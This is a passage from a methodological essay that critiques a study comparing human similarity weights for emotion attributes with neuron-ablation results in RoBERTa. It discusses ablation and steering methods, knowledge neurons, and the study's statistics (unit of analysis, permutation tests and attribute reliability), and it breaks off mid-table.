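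The psychologist Robert Nosofsky kept the geometric picture and treated the weights as attention. In Nosofsky's generalized context model, published in 1986, distance and similarity are

d(i, j) = c Σ wₖ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|

s(i, j) = e^(−d(i, j))

where xᵢₖ is the value of item i on attribute k, c is how sensitive the person is to differences overall, and the attention weights wₖ add up to 1. (The model also has a version with straight-line distances.) Researchers estimate the weights from how people sort items into categories, and attention tends to move towards the attributes that separate the categories. More attention to one attribute means less for the rest. Marginal weights have no such limit, which is why pleasantness and smile-likeness could have weights of .80 and .72 in the example when all the attention was on pleasantness.

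Similarity in this model falls steeply at first and then levels off as distance grows. This curve doesn't affect a tau, because the order of the distances stays the same, but it could distort unique weights from a sum that assumes similarity falls in a straight line with distance.

### Similar in what respect?

One person might rate the similarity of approval and disapproval as 1 because they are opposites, while another might rate it as 7 because both are judgments of what somebody has done. The philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called similarity "a pretender, an imposter, a quack", argued in 1972 that the question of whether two things are similar has no answer until someone specifies the respect in which to compare them. Any two things share countless properties and differ in countless others. Once the respect is clear, Goodman thought, the word "similar" adds nothing.

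The objection is directly relevant to the emotion study because Li and colleagues gave their participants no criteria. If Goodman is right, the participants had to supply their own, and a human weight reflects whichever criteria they happened to use.

In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accept that things are similar only in particular respects, but deny that this makes similarity arbitrary. They argue that the context and the act of comparing fix those respects in systematic ways. In an experiment they cite, people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar when thinking about pets than when given no context. The pet context brought out properties that the two animals share.

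In their own experiment, students compared an ambiguous drawing with one of two clearer ones, listing what the pair had in common and how they differed. One ambiguous drawing could be seen as an object with three prongs or four. Students tended to see the same number of prongs in it as in the clearer drawing beside it. For the average ambiguous drawing, about 16 students described it in a way that fitted the clearer one, and about 5 described it in a way that did not.

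Medin and colleagues also argue that Goodman overlooks how people combine properties. Most similarity judgments draw on several respects at once, and we still need to explain how people combine these into a single answer. Hahn et al. (2003) reply more practically that the best defence against the charge of vagueness is the success of theories with explicit measures of similarity.

Critics respond that the apparent stability may come from assumptions that researchers and participants share about which properties are relevant, an objection Medin and colleagues acknowledge. In the emotion study, psychologists chose the fourteen attributes from existing theories, so a good fit might partly reflect what educated English speakers expect to matter about emotions.

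The reply to Goodman is convincing as a defence of similarity judgments, but it limits what a weight can measure. If context determines the respects in which things are compared, a weight describes people doing a particular task, not people in general. And if each comparison brings out its own properties, even one person doing one task may have no single weight for fairness. Fairness might matter a great deal in comparing anger with disappointment and hardly at all in comparing joy with grief. The human weight for fairness would then summarise 351 comparisons in which fairness varied in importance.

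It is less clear how much the surrounding items change the weights. Tversky proposed that features gain weight when they help to sort the items being compared, an effect called diagnosticity. When people were asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent chose Hungary. The options then included two Scandinavian countries instead of two communist ones, so geography replaced political system as a natural way to sort them.

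However, Norway might just have taken votes from Sweden, because people who thought Austria resembled a Scandinavian country now had two to choose from. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tested this in four replications with analyses planned in advance. When people chose one option, the effect appeared but was small (0.23 standard deviations). When people ranked all the options, which removes the problem of split votes, the average effect was 0.09 and not distinguishable from zero, although one of the four studies found a clear effect. Diagnosticity is therefore weak evidence that weights shift with the set of items, but the comparison of the snake and the raccoon doesn't depend on it.

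The choice of emotions can change a marginal weight even if people judge the emotions in the same way. In a study of only unpleasant emotions, the emotions would differ little in pleasantness, noise would account for more of the differences in people's judgments, and the tau for pleasantness would probably fall. The weights in the emotion study are therefore specific to its 27 emotions.

### Whose weights?

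Li and colleagues compare each attribute with every participant's judgments but compare the model with a single human list. They note elsewhere that people have "reasonable but profound individual differences" in their knowledge of emotions. Averaging can hide these differences. Suppose ten of the 61 participants relied heavily on arousal, each with a tau of .60, and the other 51 ignored it, each with a tau of 0. The average would be about .10, the same as if everybody gave arousal a little weight. The non-significant result for arousal in the emotion study could therefore mean that nobody uses it, or that a minority does.

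Evers and Lakens use a similar case to explain split votes. If half of a population thinks a neutral face is most like a frowning one and half thinks it is most like a smiling one, the percentages make people look undecided, although every individual has a firm view. Averages can make a comparison with a language model misleading in the same way. If half the participants judged by pleasantness and half by fairness, a model that weighted the two equally would match the average perfectly without matching any participant.

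People differ in which attributes they compare. Medin and colleagues describe research in which beginners sorted physics problems by their surface features and experts sorted them by the principles needed to solve them. A five-year-old asked how a cloud is like a sponge typically says that both are round and fluffy, while an adult says that both hold water and give it back. A therapist and a teenager might likewise use different attributes to compare remorse and embarrassment.

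The attribute ratings are averages too. A participant who finds pride unpleasant may judge it similar to embarrassment for that reason alone. The calculation uses the group's rating, so if the group finds pride pleasant, this judgment would lower the participant's tau for pleasantness. Having the same people rate the attributes and judge the similarities would separate disagreement about what an emotion is like from disagreement about what matters in comparing emotions.

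### Comparing words and comparing feelings

In the similarity task, people compared words and did not have to feel or remember anything. Blind people can judge which colours are alike, so a person can make such judgments well without having had the experience. Likewise, someone who has never lost a friend or relative can say that grief is closer to sadness than to amusement.

Human weights may therefore partly reflect what people have learned from language. This makes the comparison with RoBERTa a weaker test of language against experience than it may seem, because people could have drawn on the same kind of knowledge as the model. If they did, agreement would show that people and the model have learned similar things from words, but we would learn little from it about how people organise their feelings.

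The task may also favour some attributes over others. The appraisal ratings come from recalled events, but the similarity judgments involved only words. Someone remembering a particular betrayal may be keenly aware of how unfair it was, yet barely think about fairness when comparing the words "anger" and "disappointment". Arousal may be underweighted for the same reason, because it is easier to notice in a feeling than in the feeling's name. Researchers could test this by asking people to recall an episode of each emotion and then compare the episodes. If arousal had a clear weight in that task, its lack of one in the emotion study would be due to the use of words, not to how people experience emotions.

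## What does switching off neurons measure?

If switching off RoBERTa's fairness neurons reduces its accuracy at recognising emotions more than switching off random neurons does, Li and colleagues infer that knowledge about fairness helps it recognise emotions. This inference holds only if the drop comes from losing information about fairness. Several other things can cause or hide a drop, and they may not affect all fourteen attributes equally.

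### Present or used

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes a clear case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. One neuron in the model's last layer becomes strongly active on about 11 per cent of the text, and its activity reliably shows which of two ways the layer is processing a word. Yet setting the neuron to zero changes the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by less than 0.1 per cent.

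A match between a neuron's distances and the distances in pleasantness shows that information about pleasantness is present, but not that the model uses it. Ablation is meant to test whether it does. In the emotion study, for example, information about the disgusted face is present in RoBERTa, but there was no evidence from ablation that the model uses it.

Li and colleagues recorded each neuron's value before the function GELU, which brings large negative numbers close to zero. This makes a gap between presence and use more likely. Suppose a neuron has values of −3 for joy, −5 for sadness and −5.5 for fear. Its distances are in the same order as the distances in pleasantness, so it counts as a pleasantness neuron. But GELU turns −3 into about −0.004 and brings the other two values even closer to zero, so the neuron's output is almost the same for all three emotions. Setting it to zero would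 change almost nothing. If many of an attribute's top 4,000 neurons were like this, switching them all off would lower accuracy only slightly, even if RoBERTa relied heavily on the attribute through other neurons. Recording the values after GELU would avoid the problem.

### What zeroing adds

Suppose another neuron has a value of about 3 for every comment, but varies between 2.9 and 3.1 with the fairness of the situation. Setting it to zero removes both the variation that carries information about fairness and the steady 3 that later layers have always received. This puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, so RoBERTa may make mistakes that have nothing to do with fairness.

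*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that zero is an arbitrary choice and favours replacing an activation with its average or with its value on another input. Both methods remove only the information that varies between inputs. In the example, the neuron would stay at 3 and lose only its information about fairness.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how much difference this makes. They distinguish two ways in which replacing an activation does harm. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing puts in false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or as something unlike anything it met in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they look for the constant that does the least damage:

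a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(Mₐ(X), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact model's output for input X, Mₐ(X) is the output with one component fixed at a, L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E averages over inputs. A constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the input. Fixing the component at any constant therefore removes the same information, and any harm beyond the minimum comes from spoofing.

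Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences in which one named person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did only 11.1 per cent as much harm as replacing it with zero, so most of the apparent effect of zeroing was spoofing.

The order of importance also changed, which matters more for a correlation. Li and Janson used as their standard the harm from swapping in activations from the same sentence with different names. The harm from the best constant had a rank correlation of .907 with this standard, compared with .825 for averages and only .590 for zeroing. If zeroing reorders the fourteen attributes in a similar way, the .473 in the emotion study could be too high or too low.

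These results come from one simple task, and the components were much larger than neurons. Zeroing does not always mislead. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) repeated their ablations with averages instead of zeros, and their conclusions held. Repeating the emotion study's ablations with averages would show whether its correlation of .473 depends on using zeros.

### Shared neurons and spare neurons

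*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) explains that a single neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated inputs, because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and encode each concept as a combination of many neurons. A fairness neuron may therefore also carry information about pleasantness. The drop in accuracy when fairness neurons are switched off, like a marginal weight, includes the effects of everything those neurons do, not just the effect of fairness.

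Spare neurons have the opposite effect. Suppose RoBERTa answers "yes" in the remorse task if either of two neurons signals wrongdoing, whereas only one neuron signals sadness. Removing one of the wrongdoing neurons doesn't hurt performance, because the other still works, but removing the sadness neuron does. Sadness would then seem more important than wrongdoing only because wrongdoing has a backup. A model could well have more backups for the attributes it relies on most, and ablation would then underestimate their importance.

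Backups may also lie in different layers. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026), switching off emotion neurons in every layer harmed performance more than switching them off only in the bottom, middle or top layers. This fits the idea that layers can compensate for one another, but switching off neurons in every layer also switches off more neurons.

How much a group of neurons seems to matter also depends on its size. Li and colleagues removed the same number of neurons for every attribute, which may not treat the attributes equally. Suppose 500 neurons carry information about fairness and 8,000 carry information about pleasantness. Removing 4,000 for each attribute would take out all the fairness neurons, along with 3,500 that barely track fairness. It would leave half of the pleasantness neurons in place, possibly enough for the model to keep using that information. At a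 cut-off of 500, fairness would still lose all its neurons, while pleasantness would lose only 500 of its 8,000. No single cut-off treats both attributes alike, so a score that combined all seven cut-offs would be less arbitrary than the highest of the seven correlations.

### A fairer comparison than random neurons

Random neurons may differ from the fairness neurons in more than their relation to fairness. If a neuron's activation hardly changes between the 27 emotion prompts, noise will usually hide any match with an attribute. The fairness neurons therefore probably respond strongly to differences between emotions, while many random neurons may hardly respond. Switching off neurons that respond to emotion could worsen performance on every emotion task, whether or not fairness matters.

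An experiment on models that process speech shows how misleading a random control can be. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, looked for neurons belonging to particular emotions, such as anger. They chose neurons in several ways, switched off 0.5 per cent of the total each time, and measured how well the model recognised both that emotion and the others. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for one of their three models, Audio Flamingo 3:

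| Neurons switched off | Same emotion | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|
| often active for the emotion | −34.6 | −35.3 |
| unusually active or inactive for the emotion | −15.2 | −2.0 |
| random | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Removing the neurons in the first row harms the other emotions as much as their own, so they are not specific to any one emotion. Compared with random neurons, they still seem extremely important for their own emotion. Removing the neurons in the second row does less damage overall, but most of it is to their own emotion. Only the comparison with other emotions reveals this difference.

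The neurons in the emotion study had to match an attribute, so frequent activity alone did not qualify them. They may be more like the neurons in the second row, but a random control cannot show whether they are.

One remedy is to match the control neurons for responsiveness. For each fairness neuron, researchers would measure its average activation and how much that activation varies across the 27 emotions, then pick a neuron from the same layer with similar figures but whose tau with fairness is close to zero. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that RoBERTa gets 78 per cent of the remorse cases right with random neurons switched off and 73 per cent with the fairness neurons switched off. If it gets 74 per cent right with the matched neurons switched off, only 1 point of the 5-point gap comes from tracking fairness, and the other 4 come from losing neurons that respond to emotion.

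Matching could change the .473 correlation as well as the size of the drops. Unlike a single random control, matched controls would differ between attributes, because some attributes may have more responsive neurons than others. However, a neuron that responds strongly to emotions but not to fairness probably tracks something else, such as pleasantness. Removing it would cause a drop of its own, so the matched control could make fairness look less important than it is.

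A second remedy is to use neurons chosen for a different purpose, as Zhao and colleagues did. Li and Subramani did the same for six tasks, including addition and school science questions. They measured specificity as

gap = loss on a task without its own neurons − average loss on that task without another task's neurons

For individual neurons, the average gap was 29.4 or 26.8 percentage points, depending on the method used to find them. For larger components, it was 0.7 or 5.4 points. Small groups of neurons can therefore matter much more for one task than for others. But the important neurons varied greatly from one example to the next. Neurons important in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 per cent of the important neurons in any one example. A fixed list of 4,000 fairness neurons might likewise miss most of what RoBERTa uses on a particular comment.

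In the emotion study, each group of neurons corresponds to an attribute and each task to an emotion, so no task corresponds to fairness. Researchers would first need to predict which emotion tasks fairness should matter to most. For instance, unfair events often cause anger, so removing the fairness neurons should harm the anger task more than the surprise task, and the gap should be larger than when the arousal neurons are removed. Damage that affects all emotion tasks equally would cancel out in this comparison. Such general damage could also explain why Li and colleagues found no separate groups among the 27 tasks.

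### Do neurons store knowledge?

Li and colleagues based their method on earlier work that linked the values of individual neurons to what a model knows. According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that feed-forward layers work like a memory, in which some neurons recognise a pattern and others adjust the prediction accordingly. In 2022, Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neurons" and argued that a fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada, depends on two to five neurons. They found that setting these neurons to zero made the correct answer less probable. Also in 2022, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle layers recall a fact and later layers copy it into the answer.

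Niu and colleagues call the idea an oversimplification at best. Using Dai's method on BERT, the model on which RoBERTa is based, they could locate grammar as easily as facts. One neuron was associated with "this" and "that", and another with "these" and "those". Suppressing the second neuron lowered the probability of plural words, and also of "scattered", which is not plural but often appears before plural nouns. The neuron seemed to track which words occur together rather than the grammatical rule. A fairness neuron might similarly respond to wording that often accompanies unfair situations.

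Suppressing these neurons also changed probabilities much more than answers. It reversed at most 5.2 per cent of the model's answers, and Niu and colleagues conclude that the rest of the network determines the final answer. Such changes in probability may not affect accuracy. If removing some neurons lowers the probability of a correct "yes" from .95 to .60, the answer is still "yes" and accuracy doesn't fall. Measuring the change in probability would give a more sensitive estimate of model importance.

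Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts had similar limits. After an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

Balogh continued the dispute in 2026 by applying Dai's method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. The method picked out the same eight neurons repeatedly, each for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. If the neurons stored particular facts, it should have picked out different ones for different prompts. Setting the top 20 neurons for each prompt to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh infers that these neurons direct the flow of information rather than store facts, but leaves open whether the same is true of BERT.

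Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They searched the model Qwen2.5-7B for single neurons that respond consistently to one person or place. When they reversed and tripled the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to .123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at .996. Of 200 such neurons, 131 passed their test for a specific effect.

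They also ran the reverse experiment, replacing the name in a question with "X" and activating the neuron for the missing person or place. On questions the model could normally answer, the correct answer was among its top five predictions 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent when they activated a neuron for someone or something else. This is strong evidence that some neurons give access to particular knowledge. But the effects were weaker in the other models they tested, and they chose the strength of activation separately for each name, which may have inflated the result.

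Researchers still use Dai's method. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for example, uses it to find neurons connected with knowledge about social bias. But *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that later work has questioned whether such interventions locate knowledge. The method's success with names doesn't show that it works for emotion attributes. Obama is relevant to few texts, so one neuron can be active only for those, but fairness applies to some degree to every emotion, so information about it is more likely to be spread over many neurons.

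### Steering instead of removing

Researchers can avoid choosing neurons altogether by looking for a direction in the model's activations. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025). They used 6,800 short accounts of emotional events whose writers had rated them on appraisals such as pleasantness and other-agency (how far somebody else caused the event). At each layer, they fitted a linear probe, a formula that predicts the rating from the activations:

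predicted rating = v · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, v is the list of their weights, and b is a constant. Moving the activations in the direction that v defines raises the predicted rating.

A successful probe again shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, Tak and colleagues pushed the activations along the direction and observed which emotion the model named. They first removed from v whatever the directions for the other appraisals could account for, leaving a remainder z. This serves the same purpose as calculating a unique weight. They then changed the activations to

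x + βz / ‖z‖

where ‖z‖ is the length of z and β sets the strength and sign of the push.

At layer 9 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, the results fitted appraisal theory. Raising pleasantness made the model answer "joy" and "pride" more often, and lowering it led to more "sadness", "guilt" and "anger". Raising other-agency led to more "anger", and lowering it led to more "guilt".

In the last layers, the probes could detect the appraisals clearly, but pushing activations along the appraisal directions had no effect. Information about the appraisals was still present, but the model no longer used it to choose an emotion. Someone using only probes would have concluded that the appraisals were important in these layers, even though changing them made no difference.

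Tak and colleagues also tried switching off parts of layers by setting activations either to zero or to random numbers with the same overall size. Both methods did the most damage around layer 10, so this result does not depend on using zero. In another experiment, they copied activations from one account into another to transfer its emotion. This was harder in larger models, where they had to replace activations in several neighbouring layers at once, as one would expect if larger models have more backups.

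Researchers could use steering to measure how important each attribute is to the model, by pushing activations along each attribute's direction by a standard amount and recording how much the answers change. If activations normally vary by 20 units along the pleasantness direction and by 2 along the fairness direction, a push of 5 is small for pleasantness but large for fairness. Scaling each push to the normal variation would make them comparable, although a large push can still take the model into states it doesn't normally reach.

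Tak and colleagues caution that appraisals in the model may only be correlated with emotions, or that emotions may influence appraisals rather than the reverse. They also analysed only accounts where the model named the same emotion as the writer, so their results don't show how it fails. Even so, steering along z is better suited to separating one attribute from the others than zeroing thousands of neurons is.

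### Switching off concreteness

A 2026 experiment brings ablation closer to human judgments. Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Human-Aligned Representations of Semantic Concreteness?*, studied concreteness, which is high for a word like "banana" and low for a word like "justice". They found the neurons that contributed most to predicting concreteness and set them to zero. They then compared the model's own concreteness ratings with people's:

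| Model | Intact | Without concreteness neurons | Without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-IT | .472 | .189 | .423 |
| Qwen3-8B | .740 | .660 | .695 |

(The .472 is a correlation between ratings and has no connection with the .473 in the emotion study.)

Switching off the selected neurons lowered the correlation by .283 in Gemma, compared with .049 for randomly chosen neurons. In Qwen, the selected neurons lowered it by .080 and random ones by .045, more than half as much. The evidence that particular neurons support human-like ratings of concreteness is much stronger for Gemma than for Qwen. Qwen may have more neurons that can compensate for those switched off, or the method may have selected the wrong neurons.

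Yao and colleagues also used the models' activations to predict activity in the angular gyrus, a brain region involved in processing meaning. Removing concreteness neurons lowered the prediction score by .042 in Gemma and .010 in Qwen. Removing random neurons raised it by .004 in Gemma and .032 in Qwen. Most of the difference between the two conditions in Qwen comes from the unexplained improvement after random neurons were removed, so it is weak evidence about concreteness.

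Like the emotion study, the experiment did not check whether removing neurons for one attribute also damaged ratings of others. If removing the concreteness neurons also worsened the models' ratings of pleasantness, the damage would not be specific to concreteness. The results also do not measure how much weight a model gives concreteness, because a model could rate it well and still ignore it when comparing concepts. To measure something closer to a human weight, researchers could give a model the same task as the people, judging how similar pairs of concepts are, before and after removing the neurons for each attribute.

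## How strong is a correlation across fourteen attributes?

The ablations in the emotion study produce one accuracy drop per attribute in each task, and there are only fourteen attributes. Li and colleagues report an average correlation of .473, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if there were no real relationship, so a value this small would normally count as overwhelming evidence. But this p-value depends on treating the 27 tasks, not the fourteen attributes, as the sample.

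### Tasks or attributes?

Suppose 27 teachers mark the same fourteen essays, and a researcher wants to know whether neat handwriting earns higher marks. The researcher correlates each teacher's marks with the neatness of the essays and gets about .47 nearly every time. Another teacher would probably produce a similar figure for these essays. But perhaps the three neatest essays were also the best argued. Adding teachers would not rule this out, because they would all read the same essays, so the researcher needs more essays to learn about handwriting in general.

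In the emotion study, the tasks are like the teachers and the attributes are like the essays. The very small p-value is good evidence that the correlation would be positive for another emotion task with these attributes, but not that it would extend to other attributes, such as how long an emotion lasts or how willing people are to admit to it.

The unit of analysis is the thing that counts as one independent observation. The choice of unit also matters in brain research. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a t-test across the people in an experiment accounts only for differences between people, so it does not justify conclusions about pictures or sounds that the experiment left out.

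The spread of the 27 task correlations indicates how much the tasks have in common. Li and colleagues report t(26) = −16.714 and a standard error of .030. (The minus sign is odd, because the correlation is positive. They probably correlated the human weights with the change in accuracy, which is negative when accuracy falls, and then reversed the sign of the correlation but not of t.) The .030 cannot be the standard deviation of the correlations, since t would then be about 89. The standard deviation is therefore .030 × √27, or about .16 on Fisher's scale. If each task had used its own random set of fourteen attributes, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of 1/√11, or about .30. The actual figure is about half that, as one would expect if the correlations share most of their sampling error.

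### Counting attributes instead

A test that treats attributes as the sample gives a very different answer. Li and colleagues do not report one, so the figures below are a new calculation from their published average. For one correlation r across n attributes,

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With r = .473 and n = 14, t(12) is 1.86 and the two-sided p-value is about .09. Fisher's transformation turns .473 into .514, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) = .30. The 95 per cent interval, converted back to correlations, runs from about −.08 to .80, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a very close one. Since r² is .22, the human weights would account for 22 per cent of the variation in accuracy drops between attributes.

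Li and colleagues predicted a positive correlation and used a one-sided test. Across attributes, a one-sided test gives a p-value of about .04, just inside the usual threshold of .05. The evidence is borderline whether the test is one-sided or two-sided.

Fourteen attributes are also too few to detect a relationship of this size reliably. With a two-sided test, a correlation has to reach .53 to be significant. If the true correlation were .473, a study with fourteen attributes would produce a significant result only about 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent would take about 33 independent attributes. Finding that many may be difficult. For example, Li and colleagues asked people 38 questions about emotional events and could reduce the answers to six attributes.

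Li and colleagues chose the fourteen attributes deliberately from the main theories of emotion rather than sampling them, but the study draws conclusions about knowledge of emotions in general, so the correlation needs to generalise beyond those fourteen. Even for someone interested only in those fourteen, it is useful to know how easily the human weights and accuracy drops could line up by chance.

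### Why .473 may be too low

The .473 that the calculation above treats as a single correlation is an average of 27 noisy ones. Averaging the drops before computing a correlation would probably give a higher figure. The noise may be considerable, since RoBERTa's accuracy on the grief task before any ablation had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across the twelve random seeds, compared with 0.4 for gratitude.

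How much averaging would raise the correlation depends on how closely the tasks' lists of drops resemble one another. If c is the average correlation between two tasks' lists, and every list is on a common scale, then

correlation for averaged drops = .473 / √(c + (1 − c)/27)

| Average correlation between tasks (c) | Correlation for averaged drops | Two-sided p across 14 attributes |
|---|---|---|
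| .9 | .50 | .07 |
| .8 | .53 | .05 |
| .5 | .66 | .01 |

The preprint gives neither c nor the correlation for averaged drops, but the spread of the 27 correlations (a standard deviation of .16) allows a rough estimate of both. If the lists vary from task to task as much in ways related to the human weights as in other ways, c is about .8 and the correlation for averaged drops is about .53, with a p-value close to .05. Li and colleagues have released their code, the trained prompts and the neuron activations, so anyone could rerun the ablations to get the actual figure.

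If c were .8, the test across tasks would also be very unreliable as evidence about attributes. Even if the human weights were unrelated to the accuracy drops, there would be some correlation by chance, and all the tasks would share most of it. The one-sided test would then give a significant positive result about 44 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

### Overlapping attributes

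All these calculations assume that each attribute provides separate information. If someone listed every attribute twice under different names, the correlation would still be .473, but the p-value would fall from .09 to about .01 because there would be 28 rows instead of fourteen, even though the extra rows added no information.

Pleasantness and the happy face are similar enough that they probably count as fewer than two independent attributes, though they aren't exact duplicates. Overlap can also raise the correlation itself. Nobody has calculated how many independent attributes the fourteen are equivalent to. If the number were ten, a correlation of .473 would have a p-value of about .17 and a 95% confidence interval from −.22 to .85.

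### The highest of seven results

The correlation of .473, for groups of 4,000 neurons, is the highest among seven group sizes. Picking the highest result tends to exaggerate a correlation, because the highest is often the one most inflated by chance. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) warns of the same problem when researchers test many brain regions or compare many models.

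With no real relationship, at least one of seven independent results would reach p < .05 about 30 per cent of the time. The true figure is lower here because these results are far from independent, as an attribute's top 1,500 neurons are all among its top 2,000. The accuracy drops, too, were largest at 4,000 neurons. That would have been a fairer reason to choose 4,000, because it doesn't involve the human weights. Larger drops also stand out better from the noise, so a real relationship could well be easiest to see there.

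Choosing the number using half of the tasks and calculating the correlation with the other half would not help much, because both halves would use the same human weights and the same groups of neurons. An accidental match in one half would probably appear in the other. Researchers who repeat the study with new attributes could avoid the problem by fixing the number at 4,000 beforehand.

### Why 351 distances are not 351 observations

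Counting the wrong thing can also mislead researchers at an earlier stage, when they compare dissimilarity matrices. The 27 emotions give 351 distances, but each emotion is part of 26 of them. In the earlier example with four emotions, people gave fear a pleasantness rating of 2. If they had given it a 1, its distances from joy, gratitude and sadness would all have grown by one point, so a single error in that rating would affect three of the six distances.

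*Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a study of sighted and blind people, does not use ordinary tests on dissimilarity matrices because the distances in a matrix are not independent. A correlation of .15 between two matrices would have a p-value of about .005 if the 351 distances were independent, but about .45 with 27 independent observations. The 61,425 checks behind each human weight are even less independent, because each distance takes part in 350 of them.

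The blind and sighted study solved the problem by shuffling labels. In the emotion study, this would mean randomly reassigning the emotion names in one matrix and leaving the other unchanged. If grief takes the place of joy, all 26 of grief's distances move with it, so the distances in the shuffled matrix depend on each other just as they do in the real one. Repeating the shuffle 10,000 times and computing the correlation each time shows how high the correlation between the two matrices can get by chance.

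Li and colleagues dealt with the problem for the human weights by resampling the emotions. They judged that resampling would take too much computation for the neurons, so they used a signed-rank test, which assumes independent observations. They may therefore have overstated how many neurons match each attribute. This does not affect which neurons they switched off, because they chose those by the ranking of the taus, not their p-values.

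### Tests that would fit the data

The same kind of shuffling can test the correlation between human weights and model importance, this time with the names of the attributes. The example with three attributes is small enough to work through. The human weights were .60 for pleasantness, .33 for fairness and −.20 for arousal, and the accuracy drops were 6, 1 and 2. There are six ways to pair the drops with the weights:

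| Drops for pleasantness, fairness, arousal | Correlation with human weights |
|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | .87 |
| 6, 1, 2 (the real pairing) | .62 |
| 2, 6, 1 | .37 |
| 1, 6, 2 | −.00 |
| 2, 1, 6 | −.86 |
| 1, 2, 6 | −.99 |

Two of the six correlations are at least as high as the real one, so the one-sided p-value is 2/6, or .33. Fourteen attributes have about 87 billion possible pairings, but a random sample of 10,000 would be enough to estimate the p-value.

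In the emotion study, each shuffle should reassign the human weights once and use the new order for all 27 tasks. The p-value is then the share of shuffles in which the average of the 27 correlations reaches .473. This accounts for the similarity between tasks because each task's own list of drops stays intact. If the drops are on a common scale, averaging them before correlating gives the same p-value, because it multiplies the real result and every shuffled result by the same number.

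The test can also correct for the choice among seven group sizes. For each shuffle, researchers would calculate the average correlation at all seven sizes and keep the highest. They would then compare .473 with these highest values, which were selected in the same way.

Overlapping attributes are harder to handle, because shuffling separates pairs such as pleasantness and the happy face that would normally have similar weights. An alternative is to shuffle the names of the emotions in people's similarity judgments and recalculate all fourteen human weights each time. This would leave the attribute ratings and the overlap between them unchanged.

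Shuffling gives a p-value but not a range of plausible correlations. A bootstrap can estimate that range by drawing new samples from the existing data, with some items appearing more than once and others not at all. What researchers should resample depends on what they want to generalise to. In one analysis, Nili and colleagues tested their models across twelve simulated people. In another, they had brain scans from only four people, too few to generalise to other people, so they shuffled and resampled the pictures instead.

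Generalising from the emotion study to other attributes and other emotions would require resampling both. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes a complication that arises whenever two things vary together, which its authors worked out for people and stimuli. Resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times. Suppose differences between people contribute a variance of 2, differences between stimuli 3 and noise 1. The true total is 6, but the simple method gives 2 + 3 + (3 × 1) = 8. Resampling only people gives 3, and resampling only stimuli gives 4, because each result includes the noise once. The correct total is then

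2 × (3 + 4) − 8 = 6

The simple method errs on the side of caution, since it makes results look less certain than they are.

A complete bootstrap of the emotion study would take a lot of computing, because each new sample of emotions would change which neurons match which attributes, and the researchers would have to repeat the ablations every time. They could instead keep the original groups of neurons and resample only the human data and the recorded accuracy drops. That would take little computing, but it would leave out the uncertainty about which neurons to remove. The interval would also be rough, because a typical resample of the fourteen attributes contains only nine different ones.

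More data would help more than a better test. If emotions don't have 33 independent attributes, researchers could repeat the study with other kinds of concept, such as animals or occupations, each with its own attributes. Three sets of fourteen independent attributes, with a correlation of .473 in each, would give a combined two-sided p-value of about .003.

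## What can make the two sets of weights agree without shared structure?

Using more attributes would make a chance correlation less likely, but it would not remove confounds, meaning anything other than shared structure that pushes an attribute's human weight and its model importance in the same direction. The emotion study has several possible confounds. Li and colleagues calculated the human weights and the model importances from the same attribute ratings, some of the fourteen attributes may mostly reflect pleasantness, and the prompts used to obtain the model importances drew on human judgments about emotion.

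### Using the same ratings twice

Li and colleagues used the same fairness distances to calculate the human weight of fairness and to choose the fairness neurons. Noise in the fairness ratings weakens the match in both steps, so an attribute with noisy ratings may look unimportant in both people and the model.

The size of the effect is easy to work out if the ratings follow a normal distribution and the distances are squared. Call the Pearson correlation between an attribute's squared distances and another dissimilarity matrix the attribute's fit. Noise spreads the distances out without making them any better at predicting the other matrix, and the result is

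measured fit = true fit × reliability

Suppose four attributes matter equally. Each has a true fit of .30 with people's judgments and .40 with the model, and they differ only in reliability. (The figures are invented.)

| Attribute | Reliability | Measured fit, people | Measured fit, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| pleasantness | .95 | .285 | .38 |
| happy face | .80 | .24 | .32 |
| fairness | .60 | .18 | .24 |
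| control | .40 | .12 | .16 |

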